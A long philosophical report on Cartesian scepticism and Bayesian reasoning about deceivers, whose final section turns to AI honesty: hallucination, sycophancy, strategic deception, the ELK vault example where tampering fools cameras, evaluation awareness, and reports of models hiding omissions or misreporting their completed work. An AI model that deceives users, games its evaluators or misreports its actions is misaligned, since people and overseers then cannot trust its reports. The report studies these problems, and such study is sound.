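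Gel responds to Law's 2010 argument that the evidence supports an all-powerful evil God as well as a good one. According to Gel, a good God would want people to seek truth, appreciate beauty and love one another, which requires working faculties. He argues that an evil God would enjoy deceiving us for its own sake, while a good one would do so only as a last resort, if at all. Gel also distinguishes errors that inquiry could in principle remove, such as old beliefs about the age of the universe, from errors that no amount of inquiry could reveal. He expects a good God to allow only the first kind, since overcoming mistakes is part of intellectual life.

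He asks the reader to imagine starving in a labyrinth full of traps and choosing between a map drawn by a perfectly good deity and one drawn by a perfectly evil deity. Almost anyone would take the good deity's map, so we do think we know something about how a good God would behave.

Gel's case for preferring the good God's map is convincing, but preferring the map does not make it accurate. As he says, he needs only a comparison. His rule is that, other things being equal, we should prefer the hypothesis that leads less to radical scepticism. In his example, our faculties have a 95 per cent chance of being radically unreliable on one hypothesis and a 5 per cent chance on the other. The second is clearly better, but anyone who accepted it would still have a 1 in 20 chance of being wrong about nearly everything. Gel also allows that his rule may be practical rather than evidential. If so, it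 is open to the objection critics raise against Wright's entitlement, that needing something to be true does not make it more likely.

He believes that the real chance of deception under a good God is close to zero, because an all-powerful being would almost always have honest means to his ends. But by the same reasoning, such a being would hardly ever need to let anyone suffer, and there is a great deal of suffering. A believer who explains suffering by God's unknown reasons cannot easily use this argument about deception. Someone who thinks we can see why God allows suffering, for example because free will requires it, is in a better position to use it.

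### What the ignorance does to the probabilities

Climenhaga argues that sceptical theists should be agnostic if they have no idea how probable the evils we observe would be if God existed. In his example, the probability that God exists is 9/10 before we consider evil, and the probability of that evil if there is no God is 1/10. If God's existence made the evil certain, the probability of God would rise to 90/91, or about 99 per cent. If God's existence made the evil impossible, the probability would fall to 0. Since we don't know where the probability falls between these limits, we cannot say whether God probably exists. Further evidence can change the upper limit but not the lower one. Descartes would answer that he had demonstrated God's existence and did not need to weigh it against evil, but few sceptical theists claim to have such a demonstration.

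The same method shows what happens to the argument for bodies. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that God exists and that our uncorrectable inclination to believe in bodies is certain if there are any. Let q be the probability that God would give us this inclination if there were none. With even prior odds, the posterior probability that bodies exist is

1 ÷ (1 + q).

If q is 0, bodies certainly exist, and if q is 1, the probability stays at one half. Someone who says that we have no idea what q is can conclude only that the probability lies somewhere between one half and certainty. If the prior probability of bodies were 1 in 100, the range would run from 1 in 100 to certainty. Because q is a probability under the rival hypothesis, it can never lower the probability of bodies below its starting value, but God's honesty might not raise it either.

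### The missing premise

The non-deception principle can establish that bodies exist only if we add that a good God could have no sufficient reason, known or unknown, for leaving everyone in an error that nobody can correct in this life. Arnauld thought this followed from God's perfection. Malebranche found it hard to deny but not evident, and Leibniz denied it. Without this premise, someone who believes in a good God can still reasonably expect human faculties to be generally reliable and careful people to discover many of their mistakes. How confident he should be depends on how well he thinks he can judge what God would do.

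Even with the added premise, no belief about a particular body would be guaranteed. A man with a dry throat may know that thirst is a sound guide for 999 people in 1,000, but if his legs are badly swollen, he should find out whether he has dropsy before he drinks. He cannot learn from God's honesty which group he is in. To trust his thirst, he would need a further premise, either that God would step in if this sensation were misleading, or that this is not one of the exceptions. Malebranche's general laws rule out relying on the first. He can support the second only with a doctor's examination and whatever else he can observe.

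## Whether evidence can count against a deceiver who predicts the same evidence

A doctor can find out whether a thirsty man has dropsy because the disease causes signs that ordinary thirst does not. A thorough deceiver leaves no such signs, since he makes everything look as it would without him. By Bayes' rule, evidence can still count against some of these deceivers, though many people think it can count against none. The rest are improbable to begin with if we divide up the possibilities in a natural way.

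### When the likelihoods are equal

Let R be the hypothesis that our experiences come from a world of bodies roughly like the one we seem to see, D the hypothesis that a deceiver produces them, and E the experiences themselves. If E is equally probable on both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and E doesn't change the odds between them, just as a medical test that comes out positive for everybody doesn't change the odds that a patient is ill.

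In most disputes, evidence can bring together people who start far apart. Suppose a coin is either fair or double-headed. Ann starts at 10 to 1 that it is fair, and Ben at 10 to 1 that it is double-headed. Each head is twice as probable if the coin is double-headed, so ten heads in a row multiply the odds of a double-headed coin by 1,024. Ann now puts those odds at about 102 to 1 and Ben at 10,240 to 1, so both are confident that the coin is double-headed. If they disagree instead about whether there is a deceiver, and the likelihood ratio is 1, no amount of evidence will move either of them from their starting odds.

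The fact that a deceiver could produce any experience does not show how likely he is to produce a particular one, yet sceptics usually rely on it to defend the claim that the likelihoods are equal. A postman who learns that someone on his route is a billionaire, for example, should not expect a yacht, even though the billionaire could give him one.

### A deceiver with no particular plan

Huemer (2016), in *Serious Theories and Skeptical Theories*, argues that if we suppose only that a deceiver exists, we have almost no reason to expect experiences like ours. In his example, scientists stimulate a brain in a vat to give it experiences of some kind. If every possible sequence of experiences were equally probable, the brain would almost certainly have a meaningless one. To illustrate this, he had a computer make 200 pictures by giving a random colour to each point in a grid of 1,000 by 1,000.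 They all looked like the static on an untuned television.

The sceptic will answer that scientists do not choose experiences at random. Huemer agrees that we should consider what the scientists might be like, but thinks the result is much the same. The scientists might want to give the brain pleasure or the sensation of purple, or to make a simulation that was funny or morally improving. Few of these aims would lead them to produce an ordinary life in the early twenty-first century. They would also need a computer powerful enough to avoid noticeable delays and an enormous program that ran without visible bugs.

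Huemer gives no figures, but invented ones show how the argument works. Let R and D start at 0.5 each. Suppose that the probability of coherent experience is 0.2 if there is a real world and 0.002 if there is a deceiver. Then

P(D given E) = (0.5 × 0.002) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.002) = 0.001 ÷ 0.101,

which is about 1 per cent. Coherent experience is 100 times as probable with a real world as with a deceiver, so even odds become 100 to 1.

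The sceptic can object that a real world need not produce coherent experience. Its properties could be scattered at random, and accurate perception of it would then look like static. Huemer accepts this and adds to the real-world hypothesis that there are lasting objects that obey laws. He says that this gives the hypothesis no unfair advantage, because the brain, the vat and the computer are lasting objects too. That is a fair reply about vats, but Descartes's evil spirit has no body, so the sceptic can say that the spirit hypothesis needs no physical laws. It does need a spirit whose mind and purposes stay steady for years, and it is hard to say whether this is a larger assumption than lasting objects that obey laws.

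Huemer relies only on broad features of experience, such as its coherence and the absence of visible bugs. The exact details, such as the yellow cloth on the table, are extremely improbable on either hypothesis.

He makes the same criticism of a rival to Newton's theory of gravity, the theory that God simply chooses to push each planet along its ellipse. God could as easily have pushed the planets in squares, or in ellipses until New Year's Day and some other way afterwards. The ellipses we observe are therefore very improbable on this theory, whereas Newton's theory leads us to expect them.

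### A deceiver who wants exactly this

The sceptic can say more about the deceiver to raise the likelihood of coherent experience on the deceiver hypothesis. Suppose the deceiver wants people to have coherent experience like ours and has the skill to produce it. If such a deceiver exists, coherent experience is certain, so its likelihood is 1.

But the prior of 0.5 covered deceivers of every sort, so the prior for this deceiver must be lower. In the first calculation, a deceiver had a probability of 0.002 of producing coherent experience. The prior for a deceiver who is sure to produce it is therefore 0.5 × 0.002, or 0.001. The other 0.499 is the prior for deceivers who would have produced something else.

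| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of coherent experience | Prior × likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deceiver who wants coherent experience | 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Deceiver who wants anything else | 0.499 | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 0.101, and the deceiver's share is again about 1 per cent. The probability that two claims are both true is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, so adding a detail to a hypothesis can never raise its prior. A family who come home to find all their left shoes missing might suspect a burglar. A burglar who collects left shoes would explain the loss much better, but there are very few such burglars.

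Huemer also builds coherent experience into the real-world hypothesis, which lowers its prior from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises its likelihood to 1. The two likelihoods are now equal, as the sceptic wanted, but the priors favour the real world by 100 to 1.

Someone might object that a low probability is not always a reason to disbelieve, since many people think someone with a lottery ticket is not justified in believing it will lose. Huemer suggests this is because the ticket holder knows the same reasoning would be wrong about whichever ticket wins. We do not similarly know that some deceiver must exist. Huemer accepts that the deceiver has a small probability, and Schwarz, who also thinks our priors should favour the real world, gives some credence to being a brain in a vat.

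### How to divide the possibilities

The sceptic can still object to how the calculation divided the possibilities. On Descartes's hypothesis, the spirit is trying to deceive us, and showing us static would hardly convince us that there was a fire. Suppose we give the whole 0.5 to a deceiver who wants us to have coherent experiences, and leave the probabilities for the real world unchanged. The same rule and evidence then give the deceiver a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 per cent.

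The choice of 0.5 comes from the principle of indifference, by which we give possibilities equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle gives different answers when we divide the possibilities differently. Huemer discusses a traveller who took between one and two hours to cover 100 miles. If every duration is equally probable, the probability that the trip took less than an hour and a half is 1/2. But if every average speed between 50 and 100 miles an hour is equally probable, the probability is 2/3, because the trip took less than an hour and a half if the speed was above about 67.

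Huemer says that 2/3 is correct because the speed explains how long the trip took, and we should apply the principle to the quantity that explains the other. This seems right for someone who drives at a comfortable speed and has no set arrival time. But a man who must be at a wedding by noon may choose his speed to suit the time he has, and then the time explains the speed.

Novack writes in *A Defense of the Principle of Indifference* that many philosophers think examples of this kind show the principle is false. Novack defends the principle but finds Roger White's defence of it unsatisfactory. Meacham (2013), in *Impermissive Bayesianism*, also argues that White's defence fails.

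Huemer says that dividing the possibilities either by sequences of experience or by the scientists' aims and abilities strongly favours the real world. He does not claim to have a complete rule for dividing possibilities, but he says a sceptic who prefers another division has to produce and defend it. The division that gave 83 per cent is hard to defend because it gives one possible aim of a deceiver as much probability as the whole real world and leaves out agents with other aims.

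The sceptic has a better reply. We learn what scientists are likely to want, and how often programs have bugs, by watching people and using computers. Huemer remarks that he cannot write even a hundred lines of code without bugs. If the deceiver exists, these are facts about the illusion and may not apply to the deceiver. Huemer could answer that perfect skill is only a small part of the range of possible skill, which we can know without observing anybody. But one could also argue that unlimited power is a simpler supposition than any particular limit, which would make an all-powerful deceiver less improbable.

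### How much simplicity lowers the prior

Bradley grants that simpler hypotheses should have higher priors. But in his series of simulations within simulations, the first world, which contains no simulations, may still be less probable than all the others combined.

The first world's probability depends on how fast the probabilities fall from one world to the next. If each world is one hundredth as probable as the one before, the first has a probability of 99 per cent. If each is half as probable, the first has 50 per cent, and if each is nine tenths as probable, it has 10 per cent. All three rates are consistent with the preference for simplicity.

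Bradley also examines a second argument of Huemer's, which counts the versions of each hypothesis. If there is one universe, Newton's laws either hold in it or do not, which makes two versions. With a second universe inside the first, there are four. If the one-universe and two-universe hypotheses start out equally probable, the probability of the two-universe hypothesis is divided among twice as many versions, so each version gets half as much, but the two totals remain equal. The argument therefore lowers the probability of any detailed story about who is deceiving us, but not the probability that somebody is.

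Bradley concludes that such priors favour the real world only slightly, and that scepticism remains a serious alternative. But he defines both hypotheses so that they entail our experience, which sets aside Huemer's main argument. By Huemer's reasoning, simulated worlds defined this way should lose most of their prior probability, because very few possible simulations would be good enough to fool the people in them. Bradley does allow that the various arguments together might justify belief in the real world.

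### White's problem for dogmatism

Pryor's dogmatism seemed to avoid these questions about priors, because it lets us first believe that there is a hand and then infer from this that no deceiver is giving us a false appearance of one.

White (2006), in *Problems for Dogmatism*, argues that probability does not work this way. Suppose that before you look, the probability is 0.001 that a deceiver is about to make you seem to see a hand where there is none. Suppose also that the overall probability of seeming to see a hand is 0.5. If there is such a deceiver, the appearance is certain, so by Bayes' rule the probability that there is one after you have looked is

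0.001 × 1 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002.

The appearance has made the deceiver twice as probable, so the probability that there is no such deceiver has fallen from 0.999 to 0.998. White objects that the appearance can hardly have given you a reason to believe there is no such deceiver when it made that less probable.

He also argues that you needed a reason to dismiss the deceiver before you looked. If there is a hand, then no deceiver is faking one, so a hand cannot be more probable than the absence of such a deceiver. After you look, the probability of the deceiver is 0.002, so the probability of a hand is at most 0.998. If the deceiver's probability had started at 0.4 instead of 0.001, it would now be 0.8, and the probability of a hand would be at most 0.2, however clearly you seemed to see it. So the appearance can make you confident that you have a hand only if you were already confident that nobody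 was faking it.

White illustrates this with three cards in a hat, an example Luca Moretti describes in *In Defence of Dogmatism*. While you are asleep, someone draws a card at random and follows its instructions. One card says to replace your hands with perfect fakes, another says to leave them alone, and the third says to cut them off and leave stumps. Before you look, the probability that you do not have fake hands is 2/3. When you see what looks like a hand, you can rule out stumps, so the probability falls to 1/2.

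Evidence that there is a hand can be evidence against something that follows from there being a hand. The course notes *Probabilistic anti-dogmatism* (2025) explain that evidence for a claim need not support everything the claim entails. For example, learning that a hotel guest speaks fluent French makes it more probable that the guest is a French-speaking Scot, but usually less probable that the guest is a Scot.

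### Replies to White

Silins, in *Basic Justification and the Moorean Response to the Skeptic*, accepts White's calculation but keeps one part of Pryor's view. He agrees with Pryor that seeming to see a hand immediately justifies believing there is a hand, but denies that it gives us any reason to dismiss the deceiver. He thinks we do have such a reason, and could have it without looking at our hands, but that this reason is not what makes the appearance count as evidence, just as all red things might look red without looking red being what makes them red. *Dogmatism without Mooreanism* separates the same two parts of Pryor's view.

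Moretti finds this unconvincing. He grants that a belief can be justified only if we also have justification for a second belief, without being based on that second belief. For example, whenever I am justified in believing that there is a hand here, I am also justified in believing that I exist, though I do not infer the hand from my existence. But Silins has not explained why my justification for believing in the hand can never exceed my earlier justification for dismissing the fake. Moretti thinks the natural explanation is that the first justification rests on the second.

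Even if Silins can answer this, his view does not help Pryor with the deceiver. Silins says the reason for dismissing the deceiver must come from somewhere else, and mentions Vogel's appeal to the best explanation and Wright's entitlement as possible sources.

Silins points out that White's argument applies only to hypotheses that lead us to expect our experiences. One of these is the possibility that troubled Arnauld and Malebranche, that minds exist without bodies and God gives them their sensations. The argument does not apply to the hypothesis that there are no concrete objects at all, because then we would not exist to have experiences.

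Others would rather change the rules of probability. According to Moretti, Pryor allows us to have low confidence in both a claim and its denial when we know nothing about either, so the two need not add up to 1. Brian Weatherson uses ranges of probability instead of single numbers. Peter Kung keeps the usual numbers but counts some evidence as support for a claim even when it does not raise the claim's probability. Silins calls changing the model a last resort, and says that anyone who does it should give examples of other problems where the new rules work better. That demand is reasonable, because White's card example is an ordinary puzzle that the usual rules seem to handle correctly.

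Moretti himself replies that White has mistaken the evidence. White calculates with the belief "it appears to me that this is a hand", which we would expect to have if the hand were fake. But Pryor's evidence is the experience, which represents that this is a hand, and its being a hand is incompatible with its being a fake. So the experience by itself may count against the hypothesis that the hand is fake, even though the belief about the experience counts in favour of it.

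Moretti tests this with a room that has two red walls and two white ones, where a hidden red lamp makes one white wall look red. A woman who knows this faces a randomly chosen wall with her eyes shut, so the probability that she is not facing the white wall under the lamp is 3/4. Moretti thinks that when she opens her eyes and sees red, the experience may at first justify her in believing that the wall is red. But once she reflects that it looks red to her, she must consider that three walls would look red and one of them is white. The probability that she is not facing that white wall falls to 2/3, and Moretti says that this overrules the justification her experience gave her.

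This defence works well for people who never think about how things appear to them, such as small children, but not for anyone worrying about a deceiver, who has already thought about it. Moretti accepts that dogmatism then helps against the sceptic only if we have no way to give the deceiver hypothesis a prior. If we can set priors by how well hypotheses explain things, he says, dogmatism probably does not help.

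### When the prior is said to be high

Most people are willing to give low priors to deceiving spirits and brains in vats because they seem so far-fetched. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that simulations might be different, because our descendants may have the computers to run a great many of them. Bradley sets out the argument in three steps.

1. I live in a world with lots of simulated people.
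2. If I live in such a world, I am probably simulated.
3. So I am probably simulated.

Bostrom himself argued, more cautiously, that we are almost certainly in such a simulation unless civilisations like ours almost always die out before they can run them, or almost never choose to run many.

The second step again relies on indifference. Suppose that for every person with an ordinary body there are 999 simulated people whose experiences are just as ordinary. If I have no evidence about which I am, indifference gives a probability of 999 in 1,000 that I am simulated. If there were only one simulated person for every 999 people with ordinary bodies, the probability would be 1 in 1,000. So even if I were sure that simulations existed, I would need to know what proportion of people were simulated to work out how likely I was to be one of them.

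Huemer's objection to the brain-in-a-vat hypothesis is weaker against the simulation hypothesis. He said that scientists would have little reason to produce a dull, ordinary life. But people who wanted to simulate their own history would have to simulate many such lives. Adding a detail to a hypothesis makes it less probable, but only slightly if we already had reason to expect the detail. In the shoe example, the family could reasonably suspect a collector of left shoes if the police had just arrested several such collectors in the next street.

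The argument is weaker at its first step. Bradley points out that if simpler worlds have higher prior probabilities, a world with many simulations starts out less probable, even for someone who accepts the second step. The evidence that computers could run many simulations also comes from the physics of our world, which may be a poor guide to the computers outside it if our world is simulated. This does not refute Bostrom, since he can reply that if our world is real, our evidence supports the first step, and if it is not, we are already simulated. But someone who accepts his conclusion can no longer rely on ordinary physics to estimate how many simulations there are.

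Even if we are probably simulated, it does not follow that we are probably deceived. If Chalmers is right about computed vans and parking spaces, people who have always lived in a simulation are mostly right about their hands and houses, and wrong only about what these ultimately consist of. Huemer similarly thinks we would treat any theory that would explain our kind of experience and little else as we treat Copernicus's claim that the earth moves. That claim overturned a belief everyone had taken from their senses, but it did not make anyone a sceptic.

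Chalmers's reply does not cover every simulation. If the programmers gave only one person a mind, that person would be badly wrong about her friends. If they started the simulation five minutes ago with false memories, its inhabitants would be wrong about their whole past. So the deceiver hypothesis has a lower prior probability than the hypothesis that we are simulated, but we can't say how much lower without knowing what the programmers wanted.

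### What would settle the priors

Records of past contracts can settle the prior for notaries' contracts. No one has such records for deceiving spirits, but observation could change the prior for simulations. If people built thousands of convincing simulations, the first step of Bostrom's argument would become much more probable. If they discovered that no computer could have experiences, we could conclude that we are not simulated, as long as our evidence about computers was sound.

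If a deceiver copies the real world perfectly, we have to choose between the real world and the deceiver by reasoning that does not depend on observation. Huemer argues that some probabilities must be knowable in this way if we can know any. We cannot observe a probability directly, so we have to infer it from observations. But that inference requires us to know already that the observations make the conclusion probable, and if we had to infer this too, the chain would never end. The argument is persuasive, but it shows only that we have some such knowledge, not that this knowledge favours the real world over a deceiver.

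To settle the deceiver's prior probability, someone would need to justify one way of dividing the possibilities and show how quickly probability should fall as hypotheses become more complicated. Huemer's rule, which divides the possibilities by whatever does the explaining, is a start, but the example of the man driving to the wedding shows that we may need to know a lot about the world before we can apply it. A successful proof that God would not deceive us would also settle the prior, by making it zero.

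Huemer points out that if we cannot tell how probable the real world is, it does not follow that its probability is low. The sceptic can therefore conclude only that we do not know whether our beliefs about it are justified, not that they are unjustified. A sceptic who relies on the underdetermination principle needs more than our inability to show that our reasons favour bodies over a deceiver. The principle requires only that our reasons do favour bodies, and they might do so even if we could not show it.

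## What an AI system's report is evidence of

Nobody can look up how often worlds contain deceivers. People who rely on a language model have more evidence to use. A language model is an AI system that learns from a vast amount of text to continue a passage, and people now use such systems to answer questions and carry out tasks. Users can check many of a model's answers, and its developers know how they trained it. How much a false answer counts against the next one depends on why it was false.

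### Three ways a report can be false

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, imagine a model that falsely assures a user that strong clinical evidence supports a supplement as a treatment for anxiety. They give three possible explanations, and the user would read the same sentence under each. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence like those in its training text. It may have learned that the evidence is unfavourable but agree with what the user seems to believe, because its developers trained it on ratings from people who preferred agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief would serve.

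Researchers usually call a model's confident inventions hallucination, and call its agreement with users sycophancy when that agreement has been rewarded. A user who finds that a model is ignorant about supplements may still reasonably rely on it about grammar. If the problem is sycophancy, he should be wary of answers he was hoping for, and he can ask again without revealing which answer he wants. These precautions are not enough against a model with an objective of its own, because it would give accurate answers whenever they served that objective.

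The boundaries between kinds of false report are not sharp. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats hallucination and sycophancy as mathematically the same failure, in which a system does not distinguish its real objective from something easier to observe. In sycophancy, agreement replaces honesty, and in hallucination, fluency or confidence replaces accuracy. Similarly, a pupil who gets marks for confident guesses but none for blanks will learn to guess, and his wrong answers will come partly from ignorance and partly from the marking. Shi and colleagues also place side effects of training and deliberate strategy at opposite ends of one scale.

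### Deception without human-like belief

Lying ordinarily means stating what you believe to be false so that your hearer will believe it. Whether a language model has beliefs or intentions in this sense is disputed, so many researchers define deception without those terms. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) takes its approach from the study of animal behaviour. A plover that drags its wing as if broken can lead a fox away from the nest, and a biologist can call this deceptive without deciding what the bird thinks. In *AI Deception* (2025), the test is similarly whether a system's signals give the receiver false beliefs and lead to actions that benefit the system.

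Shi and colleagues do not require a benefit and count as deception any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. This definition is useful to a regulator who wants to protect users whatever the cause. But it also covers a clock that always runs ten minutes fast, which is not the kind of deceiver Descartes imagined, an agent that produces our evidence in order to make us believe what is false.

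According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), an agent with no beliefs cannot really mislead anyone. The paper sets a low bar for beliefs, which we can attribute to a system when doing so helps predict its behavior. But it says a model's beliefs are less stable than a person's or an animal's and depend more on context.

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) offers a way to test whether a system chose to conceal something for its effect on the user. A program could flip one coin to decide whether to announce that it will trade on insider information, and another to decide whether to announce that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it would announce that it will trade and will not admit it. The program would not have chosen concealment for its effect on the user, even though the output looks like deceit.

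To test whether a model's answer depends on what it gains by misleading the user, Shkolnikov compares two falsehoods. One is denying an illegal trade the model has made, which protects its gains. The other is confessing to a trade it has not made, which gains it nothing. A model that favours both equally is merely unreliable, but if it favours only the denial, that is evidence that the gain affects its answer. In experiments on two families of models, Shkolnikov found that some behaviour looked deceptive even though the mechanism it suggested was absent. In other experiments, changing what the recipient knew changed how strongly the model favoured a deceptive answer.

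We can say that a system misleads strategically if it favours a false or misleading report because the listener's mistake would serve some objective, and would favour it less if the mistake served none. The system does not need human-like beliefs to do this. The objective may come from its instructions, as when someone reads out a misleading script that another person wrote. The source of the objective affects who is to blame, but the listener is misinformed either way.

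In another of Shkolnikov's examples, a user asks a model to choose a secret number from 1 to 10 and reply only "DONE", and later asks which number it chose. If the user repeats the game many times, keeping every step before the last answer identical and letting chance affect only that answer, the model may name 7 in one game and 3 in another. Its state before the final question was the same each time, so it cannot have already settled on 7 in one game and 3 in the other. A model's account of what it decided earlier, or why, is therefore weak evidence about what happened inside it.

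### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known example of an AI system that withholds what it knows, though the system does not lie in the ordinary sense. The paper describes an imaginary vault that an AI system protects by operating complicated machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a camera's current view to predict what the camera will show if the system takes a proposed series of actions. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions that lead to videos they would approve of.

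Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief take the diamond and feed the camera a false picture of it. The predicted video would look perfect. But the predictor could not have predicted it correctly without somehow representing the tampering, because the tampering is why the camera will show a diamond. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train the system to report such facts.

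An obvious method is to add a reporter, a part that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers train it on cases simple enough for people to know the answer, and hope it will also answer accurately in harder cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that would both answer every training question correctly.

The direct translator puts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond among those points and reports whether it is in the vault or in the robber's bag. The human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude. The table shows what each would answer in four cases.

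| What happens | What a person concludes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it after clumsily taping a photograph over the lens | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief takes it and feeds the camera a flawless false picture | Safe | Gone | Safe |

The developers can train the reporter only on cases like the first three rows, because in the last row they would mark the wrong answer as correct. Both reporters always give the right answers in the first three, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and more cases of the same kind would not change the odds between the two reporters.

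Christiano and colleagues conclude that any mistake in the training answers favours the human simulator over the direct translator. If a person labels a stolen diamond as safe, the simulator reproduces the label, while the translator is penalised for reporting the theft. Even without mistakes, they say, it is not obvious which reporter training would produce. They think adding cameras that watch one another is sensible, but worry that a capable enough system could find plans that defeat all the cameras.

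The human simulator need not aim to deceive. Like a sycophantic model, it gives the answers that training rewarded. But if the system used those answers to choose plans, the search would favour tampering whenever tampering fooled people. The vault as a whole could then behave like a deceiver even though no part of it was built to deceive.

Christiano and colleagues subtitle their report "How to tell if your eyes deceive you", but the comparison with Descartes's evil spirit is not theirs. In both cases, things would look the same whether or not the appearance was false. But Descartes can examine only experiences that the spirit may have supplied, whereas the vault's predictor contains information about the theft, even if nobody yet knows how to read it.

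Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal based on two imagined worlds with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. A human simulator, which reports what a person watching the video would believe, has to answer the same way in both worlds. The developers could therefore reward reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. But a reporter might earn this reward by responding to some other difference between the worlds, such as the voltage in a camera cable, and still be wrong about the diamond.

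### Later work on the problem

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a truthful answer, which is correct, from an honest one, which gives what the system thinks is most probable. Suppose a system receives a weather station's readings for temperature, rainfall and wind, and someone asks whether the sun was shining. Its honest answer is its best guess, which may be wrong. Rewarding correct answers might seem to teach honesty, since a capable, well-informed system's best guesses will usually be correct.

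Friedl and colleagues show why this may fail, using a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's verdicts. Even if every verdict in training is right, the system may learn either to recognise correct code or to predict what the engineer would decide. These give different results only when the code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice. They prove that a training method that does not distinguish between equally capable systems may produce one that predicts the evaluator. Their proof gives no estimate of how often this happens in real training.

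Two other papers propose ways round the difficulty. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a system that treats "the diamond is safe" and "someone would say that the diamond is safe" as different kinds of statement, so that users can ask for the fact itself. The paper accepts that such a system might contain information it could not put into words. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a model under both weaker and stronger oversight so that, in use, it draws on what it has learned about an ideal evaluator. This relies on the model correctly extending the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training, and the diamond example gives reason to doubt that it would.

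### What a track record can show

Suppose a user checks 50 of a system's answers and finds them all correct. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time has about a 61 per cent chance of producing this record, while one that is right 80 per cent of the time has about a 1 in 70,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is roughly 42,000 in favour of the more accurate system, so a short record can settle a question about ordinary competence.

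Checking answers cannot rule out a system that is always right where people can check and unreliable elsewhere, because such a system would be certain to pass. The 50 correct answers are therefore slightly stronger evidence for this system than for one that is right 99 per cent of the time on every subject. The same problem arose with the car dealer who told the truth about everything but the gearbox.

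Unlike Descartes, the user can check the report he doubts against something outside it. He can ask about things that nobody can check today but that everyone will know next month, or hire an expert at great expense to examine a few answers. The owner of the vault can go in and test the diamond. In this respect, doubt about an AI system resembles the zoo visitor's doubt about the zebra.

Knowing how an AI system was trained also helps in estimating the prior probability that it is deceptive. Developers choose what to reward, and they can judge a system by how earlier ones with similar training turned out, much as Arnauld and Nicole judged a contract by the record of notaries.

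An honest developer may still build a system that deceives its users, because it may not know how to make an honest one. Descartes could rely on the non-deception principle because he thought God was perfect in power as well as goodness. With an AI system, the value of a report as evidence depends on which answers the training rewarded. This resembles Malebranche's objection that our senses serve our survival and so need not show us things as they are. Training for approval favours answers that people find useful or agreeable, and it favours true ones only so far as people can recognise the truth or are disappointed by false answers. The comparison with Malebranche is this report's own and does not come from the research on AI.

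Raters' approval is in one way a worse guide to accuracy than survival is. An animal that misjudges the edge of a cliff falls whether or not anyone notices the mistake, but a rater marks an answer down only if he notices something wrong with it. Developers can reduce this problem by rewarding results that do not depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program runs, but many questions have no such test.

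Descartes relied on God's honesty to support the beliefs that we cannot correct. Training an AI system instead gives the most support to claims that people can correct, because those are the claims on which they can reward true answers. So a user has the least reason to rely on a developer's good intentions for claims that people cannot correct, even though he needs them most there.

An AI system's reports about its own inner states are particularly hard to assess. Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, calls this problem a "credibility trap". If developers train a system to deny that it is conscious, its denials may reflect only the training, and the same is true if they train it to claim consciousness or to express uncertainty.

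### What tests have found

Anthropic publishes a report called a system card with each new Claude model. The 2025 card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes tests in which Anthropic gave the model invented search results about the company. The user could not see these results, and the model sometimes lied by omission about them. A check for false sentences could miss such omissions. All 50 of the standard tests that Shi and colleagues surveyed covered invented claims, but only 18 per cent covered omissions.

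*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives results for different kinds of false report. The model's honesty rate was 80.0 per cent on questions that rested on a false premise, against 76.0 per cent for the earlier Opus 4.6. Its rate was 95.4 per cent on MASK, a test that puts a model under pressure to assert what it otherwise treats as false. The card also includes tests for "input hallucinations", such as claiming to have a tool that nobody provided. Anthropic later reported markedly less hallucination and sycophancy in Claude Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6.

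*Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's research, also reports improvement after the company trained models to consult written rules against deception before acting. In controlled tests, the rate of covert actions by its o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent, though rare serious failures remained. Some of the fall may reflect evaluation awareness, a system's real or apparent recognition that it is being tested. Gulf News' *AI that lies?* adds that OpenAI had seen no widespread harmful scheming in products such as ChatGPT.

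In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra. A Reuters report carried by CNA, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, cites a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The report says the model showed more deception than its predecessor, sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had or had not done, and went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The Journal's own article, republished by Mint as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, says the model was nevertheless better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help.

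Jain's quoted words are milder than "deception". In Rai (2026), *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, she says the model fell short in "how it communicates back to the user about the type of work it's done". A model might claim to have run a test it never ran because it lost track of its work, because raters had liked reports of finished work, or because the false report let it avoid further checks. The published descriptions do not show which of these happened, but they are good evidence that a model's account of its own work can be false. Developers can check such an account against a record of what the model did.

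### Whether to treat the report as testimony

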